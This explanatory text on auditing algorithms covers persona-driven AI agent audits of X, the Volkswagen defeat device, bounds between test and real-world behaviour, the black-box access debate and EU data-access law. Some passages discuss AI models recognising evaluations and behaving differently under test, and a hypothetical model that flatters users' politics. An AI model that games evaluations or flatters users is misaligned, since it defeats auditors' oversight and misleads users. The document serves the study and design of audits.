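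Other researchers have used automated accounts to study X. Efstratiou and colleagues cite a study by Ye, Luceri and Ferrara, who ran 120 such accounts during the 2024 presidential election and found that right-leaning accounts benefited most when X showed posts from people the user didn't follow. Another audit, by Duskin and others, found a small but consistent skew to the right. Neither study can show how a real user's choices would have changed the feed.

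### AI agents with invented personalities

Scripted accounts behave more simply than people do, so Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, had a language model make the choices. They wrote 14 personas from American census data and a Pew Research Center survey of political types. OpenAI's GPT-4o then played each persona on X through 80 accounts, reading posts and deciding whether to like them, follow the author, read the replies or move on. The 1,120 accounts ran from 5 to 28 November 2024. (Such accounts need invented names and birth dates, and Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler (2025), in *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research*, warn that research using false identities can raise problems under American fraud law.)

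The algorithmic feed had 39% more toxic posts and 23% more right-leaning posts, in relative terms, than the chronological feed. Right-leaning posts made up 14.9% of the chronological feed, so the increase was about 3.5 percentage points. Left-leaning posts did not change significantly.

The researchers also tested whether the location, age or gender in a user's profile affects the feed on X. For each persona, they left the profile unchanged on 20 accounts and changed the location, age or gender on 20 accounts each. GPT-4o's instructions stayed the same, so the profile could affect the feed without any change in the persona. Averaged over all personas, none of the 18 estimated effects remained significant after correction for multiple tests. For individual personas, 26 of 252 estimates were significant, about twice the 13 expected by chance, and some had opposite signs.

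### Do the agent's own biases cancel?

GPT-4o may not behave like the people it imitates. Morosini and colleagues argue that any "additive" bias cancels when they compare a persona with itself, because the same bias affects both sets of accounts. A simple model shows when this is true. Let e be the share of political posts the agent likes, and let s be 0 for the original profile and 1 for the changed one. Suppose the share of political posts in the feed is:

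share = a + b × e + c × s + d × e × s

Changing the profile changes the share by c + d × e. The term b × e cancels, so it doesn't matter that an agent that likes too many political posts sees more of them. But d × e remains, so the agent's bias affects the result if X's response to age or gender depends on how the user behaves.

Suppose c is zero and d is 20 percentage points. A real person who likes 10% of political posts would see 2 points more political content after the profile change. If GPT-4o plays that person but likes 30%, the audit will measure an increase of 6 points. The experiment would still have internal validity, because the profile change caused the 6-point increase for those agents, but it would lack external validity for the people they represent.

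The results give some reason to doubt that d is zero. The researchers conclude that the effect of a profile change depends on the persona, and the personas differ in behaviour. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the profile changes also differed. For example, one persona might become older and another younger. The averaged analysis accounted for the direction of these changes, but not their exact size or starting point.

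The comparison between feeds is less protected from GPT-4o's own habits. If the model likes more toxic posts than a person would, X may put more of them in the algorithmic feed, while the chronological feed still shows whatever the followed accounts post. The bias would then affect the algorithmic feed much more. Toxic posts were 80% more common in the algorithmic feed for left-leaning personas, with no significant difference for right-leaning ones. That could reflect how X treats left-leaning users or how GPT-4o behaves when it plays them. Morosini and colleagues accept that the model's habits may affect the size of these differences.

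An auditor could test for cancellation by changing the agents' behaviour. The instructions nudged the agents to respond to at least one post in every five. Running the same personas with a nudge to respond to at least one in every ten, or with a different language model, would show whether the effect of age or gender stays the same. Each group would need more than 20 accounts to give a clear answer.

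## Volkswagen: a system that behaves differently under test

Volkswagen's engineers programmed its diesel cars to behave differently under test, whereas the AI agents on X may have seen different feeds from real people by accident. Software in each car controlled how thoroughly the exhaust was cleaned, and it used the full controls only during official emissions tests, which the cars passed for seven years. Unlike a lender's system, engine software doesn't make decisions about people, but regulators audited it in the same way, from its inputs (how somebody drove the car) and its outputs (what came out of the exhaust pipe).

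### Three cars on the road

Researchers in Europe had found that diesel cars on the road emitted four to seven times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that contribute to smog and asthma. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-governmental organisation, awarded West Virginia University about $69,000 to find out how diesels performed in the United States, according to Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

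Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, tested three cars, labelled A, B and C to keep the makes anonymous. The university later identified A and B, the two with high emissions, as Volkswagens (*WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles*, WVU Today, 2015). A and B had the same 2.0-litre engine, but A trapped NOx on a catalyst, while B treated it with injected urea. C was heavier, with a 3.0-litre engine and a urea system. The researchers rented A and C, got B from a private owner, and found no fault codes in any of them.

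They drove the cars on up to five routes in California while a portable instrument, the Horiba OBS-2200, measured the exhaust. Cars A and B also went through the official test cycle on rollers at a state laboratory. The table gives average NOx emissions in grams per kilometre. The legal limit was 0.043.

| | Car A | Car B | Car C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official laboratory cycle | 0.022 | 0.016 | Not tested |
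| Motorway, Los Angeles area | 0.614 | 0.344 | 0.048 |
| Central Los Angeles | 0.989 | 0.809 | 0.070 |
| Hills near Los Angeles | 1.505 | 0.671 | 0.409 |
| Central San Diego | 1.480 | 0.675 | Not tested |
| Central San Francisco | Not tested | 0.815 | 0.053 |

Both Volkswagens comfortably passed in the laboratory but exceeded the limit on every route, A by a factor of up to 35 and B by up to about 20.

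B also made a trip of nearly 4,000 km between Los Angeles and Seattle, during which its emissions averaged six times the limit. But they were below the limit on flat stretches of motorway with the cruise control set at about 120 km/h. If the researchers had tested B only there, they would have concluded that it was as clean on the road as in the laboratory.

### From a difference to a cause

The study's design ruled out several innocent explanations for the gap, including a faulty portable instrument. The researchers ran the instrument alongside the laboratory's equipment while B went through the official cycle, and it measured 0.015 where the laboratory measured 0.018. An error of that size can't make a passing vehicle appear to emit 20 times the limit.

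Engine temperature should have made emissions lower on the road, because catalysts work poorly when cold and the official cycle includes a cold start, whereas every road test began with a warm engine. The people and equipment on board made the cars heavier than the weights used in certification tests, by 9% for A, 11% for B and 16% for C, but C had the largest percentage increase and the lowest emissions. Car A produced 19% to 97% more NOx on runs when it was burning soot out of its filter (the 97% came from a run that was also in rush-hour traffic), which is far too little to explain the gap.

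The way people drive on real roads was a more serious possibility. The route through central Los Angeles helps to test it, because it closely follows the streets on which the official cycle was originally based. The match isn't exact, since traffic averaged 24 km/h instead of the cycle's 34. Even so, A emitted about 45 times as much NOx there as in the laboratory, and B about 50 times as much.

The researchers could not tell from any of this what the software was doing. Thompson and colleagues suggested that B might have done so much worse than C because it had a different control strategy, a different type of catalyst or a catalyst that was too small, or because it used urea sparingly so that drivers wouldn't have to refill the tank as often. They took the laboratory results as further confirmation that A and B were "operating as intended". This was true only in the sense that Volkswagen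 had designed the cars to behave differently under test. They also warned against generalising from three cars.

Regulators needed evidence from inside the company to establish the cause. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the California Air Resources Board (CARB) spent more than a year testing cars and questioning Volkswagen. According to the charges described in the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, employees answered with data and presentations that pointed to innocent technical faults. CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* records that the company admitted in September 2015, after the agencies demanded an explanation, that the cars contained a "defeat device". EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports that about 590,000 American vehicles were affected, with emissions up to 40 times the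 standard. In 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies.

American regulations define a defeat device as a device that makes emission controls less effective in conditions a driver can reasonably be expected to meet, with some exceptions (quoted in Muncrief, German and Schultz, 2016). High emissions on the road are therefore a reason to look for a defeat device, but they don't prove that a car has one.

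In a recent British case, owners accused Mercedes, Ford, Peugeot-Citroën, Renault and Nissan of using unlawful technology to make their diesels look cleaner in tests than they were on the road. In July 2026, after a trial covering 20 sample cars, the High Court in London rejected most of the main allegations, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Bilprodusenter vant første runde i stor diesel-rettssak*. The court found some limited breaches, and the owners' lawyers plan to seek permission to appeal, as Leigh Day's *Lawyers to appeal Dieselgate trial judgment* (2026) reports.

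### How far test results can be from ordinary use

An audit measures how a system behaves on the auditor's inputs, but people usually want to know how it behaves in ordinary use. If every output is a number between 0 and 1, there is a limit to how far apart the two averages can be:

|average output under test − average output in ordinary use| ≤ total variation distance

The total variation distance is the largest difference, across all sets of possible inputs, between how often a set comes up in tests and how often it comes up in ordinary use. When inputs fall into a few categories, it equals half the sum of the absolute differences between each category's share in tests and its share in ordinary use. Meta's settlement uses the same formula to measure skew in ads.

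Suppose the output is 1 if a car exceeds the emissions limit on a trip and 0 if it doesn't. An auditor tests the car in the city and on flat motorways, but its owners also drive it in the hills.

| | Share of test trips | Share of ordinary trips | Trips over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 60% | 50% | 5% |
| Flat motorway | 40% | 30% | 5% |
| Hills | 0% | 20% | 100% |

The distance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2), or 0.2. The auditor finds that 5% of test trips exceed the limit, and can conclude that no more than 25% of ordinary trips do, without knowing how the car behaves in the hills. The true figure is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 100%, or 24%, which is close to the worst case.

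This reasoning assumes that the software responds to a city trip the same way whether or not the trip is part of a test. Otherwise three categories are too few, and the auditor has to calculate the distance from everything the software can observe. If the software can always distinguish a test from ordinary driving, then inputs that look like a test make up 100% of the auditor's trips and none of the owners', so the distance is 1. A car that never exceeds the limit in tests could then exceed it on anywhere from 0% to 100% of ordinary trips. The bound doesn't narrow that range, and neither would more tests of the same kind.

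An auditor who has records of ordinary inputs can check how easy it is to tell them from test inputs. The auditor mixes equal numbers of both, trains a classifier to separate them and tries it on new examples. If its accuracy is a, the distance between the two distributions is at least 2a − 1, so an accuracy of 90% means a distance of at least 0.8. Low accuracy is less informative, because the system may observe things that the auditor didn't record.

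A large distance shows only that a system could behave differently under test. Many automated accounts are easy to distinguish from people, for example, but a platform may not treat them differently. Recent AI models sometimes recognise that they are being evaluated, as Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), so a model may behave differently in ordinary use than in an evaluation.

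### Bringing tests closer to ordinary use

One protection is to obtain the system as a customer would. The cars came from rental agencies and a private owner, so Volkswagen couldn't have specially prepared them. An auditor of an online service can similarly use the public website or app, and so also avoid testing a bare model instead of the product built on it. But the two Volkswagens still passed in the laboratory, so the researchers also had to drive them in an ordinary way.

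Regulators can make their tests harder to predict. On 25 September 2015, a week after the EPA publicly accused Volkswagen, Bunker (2015) sent manufacturers a letter, *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing*, telling them to expect extra tests under any conditions that might reasonably occur in normal use, but not what those tests would be. CARB announced its own screening the same day, and by early November it had tested two models with Volkswagen's 3.0-litre diesel engine on non-standard driving cycles. CARB's *Defeat Device Screening Volkswagen Group of America, Inc. (VW) 2016 Test Group* (2015) reports that both showed the same kind of behaviour as the 2.0-litre cars. Later that month, Volkswagen told the EPA that every 3.0-litre diesel it had sold in the United States since 2009 had a defeat device.

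Unannounced tests can still fail if the system recognises some of them. Suppose it behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test and never mistakes ordinary use for one. Then:

measured failure rate = (1 − share of tests recognised) × failure rate in ordinary use

If the system fails 30% of the time in ordinary use and recognises 80% of the tests, the auditor will measure a failure rate of 6%. If the tests are better disguised and the system recognises 40% of them, the auditor will measure 18%. The auditor doesn't know how many tests the system recognises, but the rise from 6% to 18% is evidence that it responds to being tested, provided that inputs were assigned to the two kinds of test at random. If the two results had been the same, the system might have recognised neither kind of test or both equally well.

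Records from real use avoid the problem, since there is no test to recognise. According to ICCT (2020), more data on real-world emissions could reveal unidentified defeat devices. But the auditor no longer controls the inputs. In the example with the hills, 24% of ordinary trips exceed the limit and only 5% of test trips do. This gap is no reason to suspect cheating, because in the city and on the motorway the rate is 5% for ordinary trips and test trips alike. If 40% of the owners' city trips had exceeded the limit, the hills couldn't have explained it. The auditor would then have to look for other differences between those trips and the tests, such as traffic or cold weather, before accusing the manufacturer.

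Volkswagen's 2017 settlement with the EPA uses this approach by requiring the company to test its vehicles in use with the same type of portable instrument that was used to expose its cheating.

### The cost of disguise

The West Virginia researchers could drive a car on a public road without pretending to be anyone, but auditors of a website often have to invent a user, and making that user more convincing usually takes more deception. Xiao and colleagues examine the risks this can create for auditors under American law.

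The federal wire fraud statute applies when someone uses a material deception, with intent to defraud, in a scheme that would deprive the victim of money or property. An unpaid researcher could still be liable, because the Supreme Court has held that confidential business information can count as property. Researchers can take some reassurance from *Desnick v. ABC*, in which a federal appeals court rejected a fraud claim against undercover reporters because their only scheme was to expose bad practices. In 2021 the Supreme Court also narrowed the main computer-misuse law, which had long worried people who study platforms. But a company can still enforce its terms of service by closing accounts, as Meta did to New York University researchers who were studying political advertising on its platforms.

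Asking the company for permission would remove most of the legal risk, but it could defeat the purpose of the test. Xiao and colleagues warn that a vendor may try to steer the research, and a vendor that knows when a test is coming can prepare for it. An auditor could instead ask permission to test at any time over the next year, without giving dates or account names. That would protect against the company preparing for a particular test, but not against software that recognises tests by itself.

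Legal permission doesn't settle whether the deception is ethical. Xiao and colleagues propose that it can be justified if no less deceptive method would work, the knowledge gained is worth the deception, and bystanders face little or no harm. Deceiving a ranking algorithm is easier to defend than deceiving people. In one study that Xiao and colleagues describe, 102 automated accounts connected with more than 8,000 real Facebook users, who didn't know the accounts were fake. Fictitious job applications can also waste an employer's time, which is a reason to send no more of them than the study needs.

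Regulators may not need to deceive anyone. The EPA can require a manufacturer to supply production vehicles and can openly test them under conditions it chooses. Academics and journalists don't have that power, and some can't take much legal risk. Xiao and colleagues point out that a tenured professor is in a very different position from a graduate student who could lose a visa.

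## What more access can and cannot settle

Outside testers measured the emissions of Volkswagen's cars, but regulators learned the cause only when the company admitted what its software did. Since 2024, researchers and professional auditors have argued about whether audits of AI systems also need inside evidence.

### The dispute over black-box audits

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) compares black-box access with two other kinds. White-box access adds the system's inner workings, such as a neural network's weights (the numbers it learned in training). "Outside-the-box" access covers how the developer built and uses the system, including its code, training data, documentation and internal test results. Casper and colleagues argue that auditors with only black-box access can't study components separately, tend to miss faults that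 their chosen inputs don't trigger, and learn little that would help anyone fix the system.

Cathy O'Neil, whose company carries out black-box audits, answered each of these objections in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog, mathbabe. She agrees that such audits don't locate a fault or show how to repair it, but says an auditor's job is only to decide whether a system is harming people. She thinks whoever has to fix the system should look for the cause, because someone paid to do both jobs would have a reason to find faults, or to report only the fixable ones.

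The two sides disagree in large part about what an audit is for, and they also have different systems in mind. Casper and colleagues write mainly about large AI models, where a single rare output could be dangerous. O'Neil writes about the treatment of groups, such as Black patients assessed by a system from the health company Optum. She also works from all the records of past decisions she can get, which companies provide voluntarily or because a regulator insists. A reporter who tests a website from outside has no such records, so O'Neil's defence of black-box audits doesn't fully apply to that kind of test.

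Casper and colleagues warn that a system can pass simple discrimination tests even if its reasoning is biased, and that a developer who knows the tests can adjust the outputs for those cases alone. O'Neil replies that the reasoning doesn't matter if the system consistently passes a good set of tests. Volkswagen's cars consistently passed emissions tests for seven years, but records of ordinary driving, which are closer to the data O'Neil uses, would have exposed them.

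Her division of labour is harder to defend when the cause determines whether anyone has done wrong. Suppose lenders deny black applicants 2 percentage points more often than similar white applicants. This is disparate treatment if the lenders apply a stricter standard to black applicants, but not if the gap comes from differences in cash reserves that the auditor's data don't record. The auditor therefore has to investigate the cause before accusing the lenders of disparate treatment.

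Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, take a position between the two. They argue that auditors should always be able to query the finished system, because the same training data or model design can produce systems that behave very differently. They accept that some audits need more access, but think full access to everything the developer did is often unnecessary. They also write that black-box results for AI are "guaranteed to be faithful" to behaviour in practice. That goes too far, since software can detect a test and behave differently, and they list protection against manipulation as future work.

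### Identical outputs from different programs

Two programs are observationally equivalent if they give the same output for every possible input, so no number of queries can tell them apart. For example, two lenders might refuse everyone in the same 12 postcodes, one because the houses there often flood and the other because most of the residents belong to the blue group. Every applicant would get the same answer from both lenders. Even the code could be identical, so an auditor would need emails or design documents to find out why each lender chose those postcodes. Cen and Alur point out that blame depends on intent in much of American law, and that black-box audits can't reveal intent.

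The difference doesn't matter for other purposes. Both lenders turn away the same blue applicants, so an audit for disparate impact should reach the same result for each.

Two programs can also make the same decisions now but different ones later. If one lender keeps a fixed list of postcodes and another draws up a new list every January from the latest population figures, an audit in June might find no difference between them. To detect the difference, the auditor would have to read the code or test again in January.

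### How many queries are enough?

Auditors can rarely try every input, so they may miss a fault that a query could in principle reveal. If a share p of inputs triggers the fault, and the auditor submits n inputs chosen independently at random, then:

chance of missing the fault = (1 − p)ⁿ

An auditor who makes 1,000 queries will miss a fault that affects 1 input in 10,000 about 90% of the time, because 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ is 0.905. To reduce the chance of missing it to 5%, the auditor would need about 30,000 queries.

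The same formula gives a limit on the failure rate when an auditor finds no failures at all. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

95% upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 queries without a failure, an auditor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.3%. A system that makes a million decisions a year could still get nearly 3,000 of them wrong.

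The bound holds only if the queries are a random sample of the inputs the system receives in ordinary use, and if the system treats them as it treats any others. It also says little about small groups. If 1% of applicants have a disability that the system handles badly, 1,000 random queries will include about ten of them. Ten successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26% in that group. (The 3/n rule gives 30%, because it is less accurate for small samples.)

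Auditors often search where they expect faults instead of sampling at random. They find faults sooner, but their inputs no longer represent ordinary use. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) treat the audit as a series of bets to work out what such a search can prove, even if the auditor chooses each test after seeing the previous results and stops at any time.

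Suppose a developer claims that its system is right at least 90% of the time for every sizeable group of inputs. The auditor starts with £1 and bets that the rate is only 70% in the groups being tested. Each wrong answer multiplies the money by 0.3/0.1, or 3, and each right answer multiplies it by 0.7/0.9, or 7/9. If the system is right 90% of the time, the bet is fair, because 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 7/9 = 1. The auditor then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching £20. Six wrong answers out of 20 would turn the £1 into about £21.60, enough to reject the claim at the usual 5% level.

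A search that finds nothing supports a weaker conclusion than one that finds something. Zhou and colleagues show that it can certify the whole system only if the auditor's method would eventually find any bad group that existed. If the method is weak, passing the audit shows only that this search didn't find one.

### Who has to prove what

Cen and Alur describe an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the auditor starts from a presumption and drops it only if the evidence is strong enough. The choice of presumption can decide the result. Suppose a rule allows a screening tool to fail on at most 1% of applications, and the auditor finds no failures in 200 random queries. With 95% confidence, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1.5%. The tool passes if the auditor presumes that it complies, because the results don't contradict this. If the auditor instead presumes that it doesn't comply,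 the company hasn't yet proved otherwise and would need about 300 queries without a failure to do so.

Under a presumption of compliance, even a tool that nobody had tested would pass. Cen and Alur therefore warn that this presumption gives companies a reason to hand over as little data as possible, while a presumption of noncompliance rewards them for providing more. New York City's rules on hiring tools call for enough data for a "statistically significant" audit but don't specify which presumption to use. Because a significance test can reject a presumption but can't confirm it, an auditor who presumes compliance can meet that requirement for a compliant tool only through a false alarm.

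### What each kind of access adds

The example of the lender shows how the kinds of access differ. The lender approved everyone in the northern postcode and, as a result, approved 60% of green applicants and 45% of blue ones.

| Access | What the auditor could learn | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Code or weights | The program uses the postcode and ignores the group field | Why the lender chose that postcode |
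| Training data and design records | Whether the rule came from past decisions, and who approved it | How the finished program treats today's applicants |
| Decision logs | How many real applicants from each group the lender refused | Whether the people it refused would have repaid |
| Experiments by the lender | Whether they repay, if the lender drops the rule for a random group | Whether the result holds in later years or at other lenders |

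Access to the code for COMPAS would have settled the argument over how it uses age, which Rudin and colleagues had to infer from the edge of a plot. For a neural network, the code alone reveals much less, because the behaviour depends on the weights. Cen and Alur note that when X published the structure of its recommendation system, the public learned that half of the posts a user sees come from accounts the user doesn't follow. Without the weights, nobody could work out precisely how the system would behave.

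With the weights, an auditor can calculate which small changes to an input would alter the output most, and use this to search for rare faults instead of relying on random queries to find them. Casper and colleagues also consider a language model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. Even if an auditor's queries reveal no flattery, the model might still flatter users in conversations the auditor hasn't tried. An auditor with access to the model's internal activity could train a classifier to predict from it whether the user is liberal or conservative. If the classifier failed, that would be some evidence that the model doesn't adapt to the user's politics, though a better classifier might have succeeded.

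Training records can show why a system behaves as it does. Around 2017, Facebook's news feed gave emoji reactions five times as much weight as likes. The company's data scientists later found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. According to Cen and Alur, Facebook didn't detect the problems until 2019, and the public heard of them only from a whistleblower in 2021. An earlier audit of the training goals might have made the company justify the extra weight. At pymetrics, the training data could show whether an employer had picked an unrepresentative group of successful staff for the model to imitate.

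Decision logs, like the lender's data that the New York regulator used to investigate the Apple Card, record what happened to real people, but only in situations that have already arisen.

Experiments by the operator can separate causes that outsiders can't change independently. An ad platform could, for instance, use the same predicted click rate for men and women in a random sample of auctions and leave the bids unchanged. The change in the share of women who saw a job ad would measure the effect of the predictions. Platforms constantly run experiments to test new features, and researchers have asked for the results (Bruns, 2026, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act in Search Engine Research*). Researchers would still need a record of other changes to the system, as Meta's unreported emergency measures during its 2020 election experiment showed.

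Developers worry that deeper access could leak trade secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their analyses on the developer's servers without copying the weights, or work on site, as international inspectors do at nuclear facilities.

### When inside access misleads

An auditor with inside access can still examine the wrong thing. The university team that read pymetrics's source code confirmed that its fairness test worked, but did not establish how the models treated actual applicants.

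Inside access can also mean little more than reading what the company chooses to supply. Meta's settlement over housing ads, which led to its system for reducing skew, requires an outside reviewer to check compliance. Imana and colleagues explain that Meta proposes and pays the reviewer, currently the consulting firm Guidehouse, and that the Justice Department must consent to the choice. Every four months, Meta sends the reviewer aggregate figures for each housing ad shown at least 300 times. The reviewer recalculates the skew from these figures and checks the totals against the settlement's targets. It has no access to Meta's internal data and runs no test ads, so it can't independently check the figures.

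If an ad's eligible audience is half men and half women, and men receive 35% of the showings, the variance is 15%. If a fault in Meta's software recorded the men's share as 45%, the reviewer would calculate a variance of 5% and confirm that the ad was within the limit. There is no evidence that this has happened, but the review isn't designed to detect it.

Even accurate figures can mislead, because the targets count every ad equally. Among ads shown at least 1,000 times, 81% must have a racial variance below 10%. Imagine 100 ads, of which 81 are shown 1,000 times each and 19 are shown a million times each. Meta could meet this target by correcting only the 81 less-shown ads, which account for 0.4% of all showings. Imana and colleagues show that the settlement permits this, but they don't show that Meta does it.

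They suggest adding test ads like their own to the official review, so that it no longer relies entirely on Meta's figures. An auditor who receives source code can do a similar check by collecting past decisions from the people who received them, running those people's details through the code and comparing the results. If 300 randomly chosen decisions all match, the 3/n rule implies that the code fails to reproduce at most about 1% of decisions. Volunteers are rarely a random sample, but a single mismatch would be enough reason to ask the company for an explanation.

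### Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

The European Union has created a legal right to some inside data. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act applies to online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide from the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, describes two routes. Researchers can ask a company directly for data that is already public, under Article 40(12). For other data, Article 40(4) requires a national regulator to first approve both the researchers and their request. The regulator in the country where the platform is established decides, and most of the large platforms are established in Ireland.

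Applicants for non-public data must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and publish their results free of charge. They must also show that the data are needed to study a "systemic risk" in the EU, such as harm to elections.

The detailed rules for non-public data took effect on 29 October 2025, according to the European Board for Digital Services' *Researchers' access to platforms' data* (2025). The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) records that regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026. In mid-September, Bruns reported from a keynote by Katrin Weller, of the German research institute GESIS, that regulators had not yet approved any.

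One early rejection shows how demanding the process is. *If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes a request for TikTok data on paid political content during Romania's 2024 presidential election. The research team wanted, among other things, records of reported posts and TikTok's internal guidelines for moderators. They applied on the day the portal opened and were refused in February 2026 on five of seven counts. Although they worked full time at universities, they hadn't proved that they qualified as researchers, because their documents weren't in a language the Irish regulator accepts. Goanta and Iamnitchi advise treating an application as a legal procedure that a university's lawyers and data protection staff help prepare from the start.

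Researchers may still face difficulties after approval. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the EU’s Digital Services Act Delegated Act on Data Access* points out that if a platform objects to a request, neither the regulator nor the researcher has much opportunity to verify the objection, partly because platforms don't have to publish a complete inventory of their data. *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) adds that the law never defines "data", and that platforms interpret it narrowly to mean aggregated, predefined datasets. Researchers who accept those datasets would be in much the same position as Meta's reviewer.

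The Commission has begun to enforce researchers' right to public data. In December 2025 it fined X for obstructing their access and for other breaches (European Audiovisual Observatory, 2026). In August 2026 it extended the law's strictest rules to ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Article 40 could help with audits of Google, TikTok or YouTube, but it doesn't cover banks' lending models, courts' risk scores or employers' screening tools.

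Greater access could also make a study harder for others to check. Goanta and Iamnitchi expect contracts to prevent researchers from sharing the data with anyone outside their team. Outsiders found the surplus of reoffenders in ProPublica's COMPAS data because ProPublica had published its files. A similar mistake in a study based on Article 40 data could go unnoticed for much longer.
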